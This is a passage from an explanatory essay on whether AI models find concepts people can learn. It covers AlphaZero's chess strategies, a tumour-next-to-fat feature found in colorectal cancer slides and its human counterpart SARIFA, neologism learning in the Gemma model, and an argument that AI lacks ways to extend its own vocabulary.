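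In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn from in front of its own king. This goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe, but it gains space when Black is badly placed to respond. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using short-term tactics for long-term aims, and accept that exactly what the examples have in common may not be clear.

The teaching could fail, as it did with a second concept, which involved giving up a pawn to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but not in a new puzzle afterwards. The player had rejected the right pawn move because Black could use a rook to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced there and kept advancing the pawn.

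Other studies support the view that AlphaZero mostly uses familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's activations and human chess concepts. Poupart found units in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, that seemed to represent the safety of pieces.

AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it applies these concepts. Schut and colleagues note that players learn rules for the opening, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety, and that these rules influence which ideas they consider. AlphaZero was not taught these rules. It gives less weight than people do to the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also gets no reward for winning quickly, whereas a tired player with a good position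 may prefer to simplify the game.

On the other hand, a concept can be new even if its parts are familiar. A knight fork is an attack by a knight on two pieces at once, but it is still a useful concept. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words carry existing ideas.

The results fit best with players learning to consider familiar ideas in positions where their usual rules had excluded those ideas. To show that each direction stands for a distinct concept, researchers would need to find that players improve more on the concepts they studied than on others, or that players can sort new positions by concept. Nobody labelled the strategies in AlphaZero's training, and people had no names for the whole strategies, although they have names for most of the parts.

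### Tumour cells next to fat

Pathologists have named a pattern that a network found in images of colorectal cancer, and have learned to score it. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict from microscope slides which patients would die of the disease. The model learned from patients' survival records, without labels for tissue features that might predict survival.

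The researchers developed the model on 3,652 cases of stage II and III cancer and tested it on two other sets of 1,239 and 738 cases, all from the Medical University of Graz. It scored 0.70 and 0.69 on the two test sets for predicting five-year survival, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Known factors such as tumour stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in its risk estimates.

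To find out what explained the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network that measures how similar images are. They grouped small patches of the slides into 200 clusters based on this network's activations. The amount of each cluster in a patient's slides, taken together, explained 73% of the variation in the risk estimates in one test set and 80% in the other.

Cluster 72 had the strongest link to high risk. Three pathologists examined sample patches and described small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named this the tumour adipose feature. The survival model gave patches in this cluster an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for the highest-scoring feature that pathologists already used, tumour cells in lymph or blood vessels.

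The amount of the feature in a patient's slides predicted five-year survival almost as well as the full model, scoring 0.66 against the model's 0.68. It also predicted survival among patients whose tumours had reached the same layer of the bowel wall, so it isn't just a sign of how deeply a tumour has grown.

This unit is part of the similarity network. The risk scores show that the survival model responds to the same patches, but they don't show that it has a single unit for them.

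Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the feature. Five people studied examples and judged 200 new patches. Two were anatomic pathologists, who were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time. The other three were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time. The feature is therefore easy to see once someone has pointed it out, even without specialist training.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) went beyond patch recognition to test whether a pathologist's overall score for a patient predicts survival, using a separate set of patients. Pathologists learned to score the feature consistently, and their scores separated patients into groups with significantly different risks. L'Imperio and colleagues call this the first validation of experts learning from machine learning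 in pathology, but say more work is needed to make the scoring reproducible more widely.

### A similar discovery without the model

*The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* notes that, in the same year Wulczyn and colleagues described the tumour adipose feature, pathologists reported a very similar one they had found with microscopes. They called it SARIFA, short for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". At least five tumour cells, or one gland formed by the tumour, must touch fat cells directly at the tumour's edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

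Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the tumour adipose feature with SARIFA in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). Of 175 published patches with the feature, 66.9% also met the definition of SARIFA, including all of the 25 most typical. None of the 125 patches without the feature met it. In many of the patches that had the feature but failed the definition, a thin layer of tissue separated the tumour from the fat. Others showed mucus touching the fat without any tumour cells, or inflammatory cells and nerve tissue that resembled a tumour.

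The narrower human concept may be the better predictor of survival. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours without direct contact between tumour and fat cells, and found the tumour adipose feature in about a third of them. Patients with the feature did not have significantly worse outcomes than the rest. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but the result suggests that direct contact matters most for survival, and that the cluster also includes similar-looking tissue that matters less.

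The evidence linking direct contact to worse survival has since grown. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from seven groups with 5,932 patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, patients with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of patients without it. For death from any cause, the ratio was 1.53 in five groups with 4,545 patients. All the studies used existing records, so researchers still need to follow new patients. The review also proposes the plainer name "tumour–adipocyte contact", which describes what to look for.

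The tumour adipose feature was unlabelled in the slides and had no established name, but anyone who knows what tumour cells and fat look like can understand its description. Researchers had not previously established that this combination predicts survival. Similarly, surprise in headlines was a familiar concept whose importance became clear only after a search. The model wasn't essential to the discovery, since pathologists found nearly the same thing by themselves. But because two such different methods found the pattern, it is much less likely to be an artefact of either.

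### Later findings in cancer images

Other models have picked out tumours near fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) used clusters of image patches to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. In patients from a different source, the clusters added information beyond known factors. One cluster contained mostly fat and inflammatory cells, with occasional tumour cells. Reitsam and colleagues examined 35 sample patches from it and found direct contact between tumour and fat in only 11, so the cluster is related to the first feature but not identical to it.

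*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined how tumours that deep learning rates as high-risk differ from others, using data from more than 4,000 patients in four international groups. The high-risk tumours more often had direct contact with fat, poorly differentiated cells and tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge. Any model that learned only from survival had no labels for these features, but pathologists had names for all of them by 2026. The study is better evidence that the link to survival is robust than that models have found something else people don't know.

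*Uncovering Hidden Prognostic Patterns in Colorectal Cancer Histology Using Unsupervised Learning* (2026) provides a stronger candidate for an unnamed concept. The researchers sorted 23,341 image patches from 493 patients into 30 clusters, three of which were consistently associated with survival. They combined these three with standard clinical factors to divide patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, and the groups' survival also differed significantly among 2,590 other patients. Adding the clusters to the clinical factors produced a modest but statistically significant improvement in predictions.

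The researchers describe the patterns as visually elusive and call them Clusters 13, 19 and 24. People can refer to a cluster by its number, but the number doesn't help them recognise it. The check on further patients supports the clusters' value for prediction. To find out whether they are concepts people can use, someone would have to teach them to pathologists, as L'Imperio and colleagues did with the tumour adipose feature.

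### Giving a concept a word

The pathologists made up a new name to use among themselves. Researchers can also add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, a method called neologism learning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, its embedding, before any other processing. Hewitt and colleagues add one new token and train only its embedding. They put the token into requests such as "Give me a … answer" and pair each request with a response that has the desired property, for example being one sentence long. Training makes such responses more likely and the model's usual responses less likely, so the token gets its meaning entirely from examples.

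After training, the researchers ask the model to describe the new word. In plug-in evaluation, they replace the word with its description in the original request and check whether the answers still have the property. They measure success as

(score − usual score) / (training examples' score − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7 sentences. An average of 15.8 would close 27.1 sentences of that gap, or 65%.

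For each of seven properties, they trained a word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions:

| Property | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
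| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked very well except for long answers. They also worked well for four of five more complex concepts from AxBench, such as text about islands. For those four, answers to prompts using the new word scored about as high as answers to a prompt that described the concept.

The long descriptions are partly the work of a second model. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised the answers as an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred the property "frequent use of 'like'" from how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than from Gemma's description of it.

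A description can also score high without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127% because it produced answers even worse than the training examples. Among other things, it allowed the model to reply with a random string of characters. The test measures whether a description has a similar effect on the property, which doesn't require it to have the same meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues found that some one-word synonyms had an effect people would not expect, and they call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not learned the new word. These figures compare "lack" with no request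 at all, so they don't show how much another odd word in its place would shorten the answers.

The synonyms may also partly reflect the word each new embedding started from. Before training, each was a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single". For short answers, which started from "accurate", the model's synonyms included "exact" and "precise". For frequent use of "like", which started from "single", the synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", and they had almost no effect.

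A machine-only synonym is a strange pairing of a word and a concept, not an unnamed concept. "Lack" refers here to brevity, which people already understand. All seven properties in the main test also had names before the experiment began.

Another test came closer to a concept that people can't easily recognise. The researchers trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers with a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer. The third property has an exact definition, but a reader couldn't reliably judge it by eye. Asking for it with the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the researchers asked for all three properties at once, the combined scores were 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for examples.

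The same method could create a word for a discovered unit, using texts that strongly activate the unit as training examples. The model's description of the word would be a hypothesis about the unit, and plug-in evaluation would be a first test. But if no existing words express the concept, the new word might work well even though every description fails.

### Do models extend their own vocabulary?

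In all these cases, people helped turn a pattern into a named concept. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that this is a basic limitation of current AI. They accept that models form concepts, but say that models inherit these from their training data and mostly recombine them, without determining when their vocabulary needs to grow. They call this the vocabulary gap.

Their standard for a worthwhile new concept has two parts. Let L(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that a system can find within a fixed amount of searching, and L′(*f*) the length once the new concept is available. The first condition is that

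cost of defining the concept + sum of L′(*f*) < sum of L(*f*).

If a concept takes 10 symbols to define and shortens each solution by 3, it reduces the total length over four tasks but not over three. The second condition is that the concept makes some tasks solvable that could not be solved before with the same amount of searching. As written, this makes the first condition almost redundant, because Cao and Yang count an unsolved task as infinitely long. Any concept that made every task solvable would then meet the first condition, however long its definition.

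To illustrate the gap, they imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would create the concept of number by itself and add it to its vocabulary for later use, and say that no current system does this.

In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported that a network trained only to classify objects in photographs contained units that responded to particular numbers of dots. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found similar units in networks with random weights, so training isn't necessary for them. But a unit that responds to five dots is far from a concept of number that a system can use for counting, comparing and adding.

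Cao and Yang mention one partial exception, DreamCoder. This system solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into new functions, and uses those functions in later tasks. It therefore extends its own vocabulary, but within a formal language, and people supply the tasks and the test of success.

AlphaZero is another difficult case for their argument. It learned only from its own games, so its concepts can't come from human games, and "inherited" describes them poorly. But people supplied the rules and the goal of winning, and researchers searched for AlphaZero's strategies, selected them and taught them. People also had a role in identifying the tumour adipose feature, which was one cluster among 200 until they examined it.

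The second problem Cao and Yang describe is the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging which new concepts are worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but applying it takes a long time. For example, researchers needed years of survival records to learn that contact between tumour and fat mattered. In chess, researchers can test a concept much faster with a student program.

Valuable concepts are harder to recognise when existing standards can't measure their value. Cao and Yang's examples include "entropy" and "gene", which proved useful through theories and experiments that nobody could have formulated without them. AlphaZero's strategies and the tumour adipose feature don't test whether AI can recognise such concepts, because people already judged success by chess wins and cancer survival before looking for new concepts.
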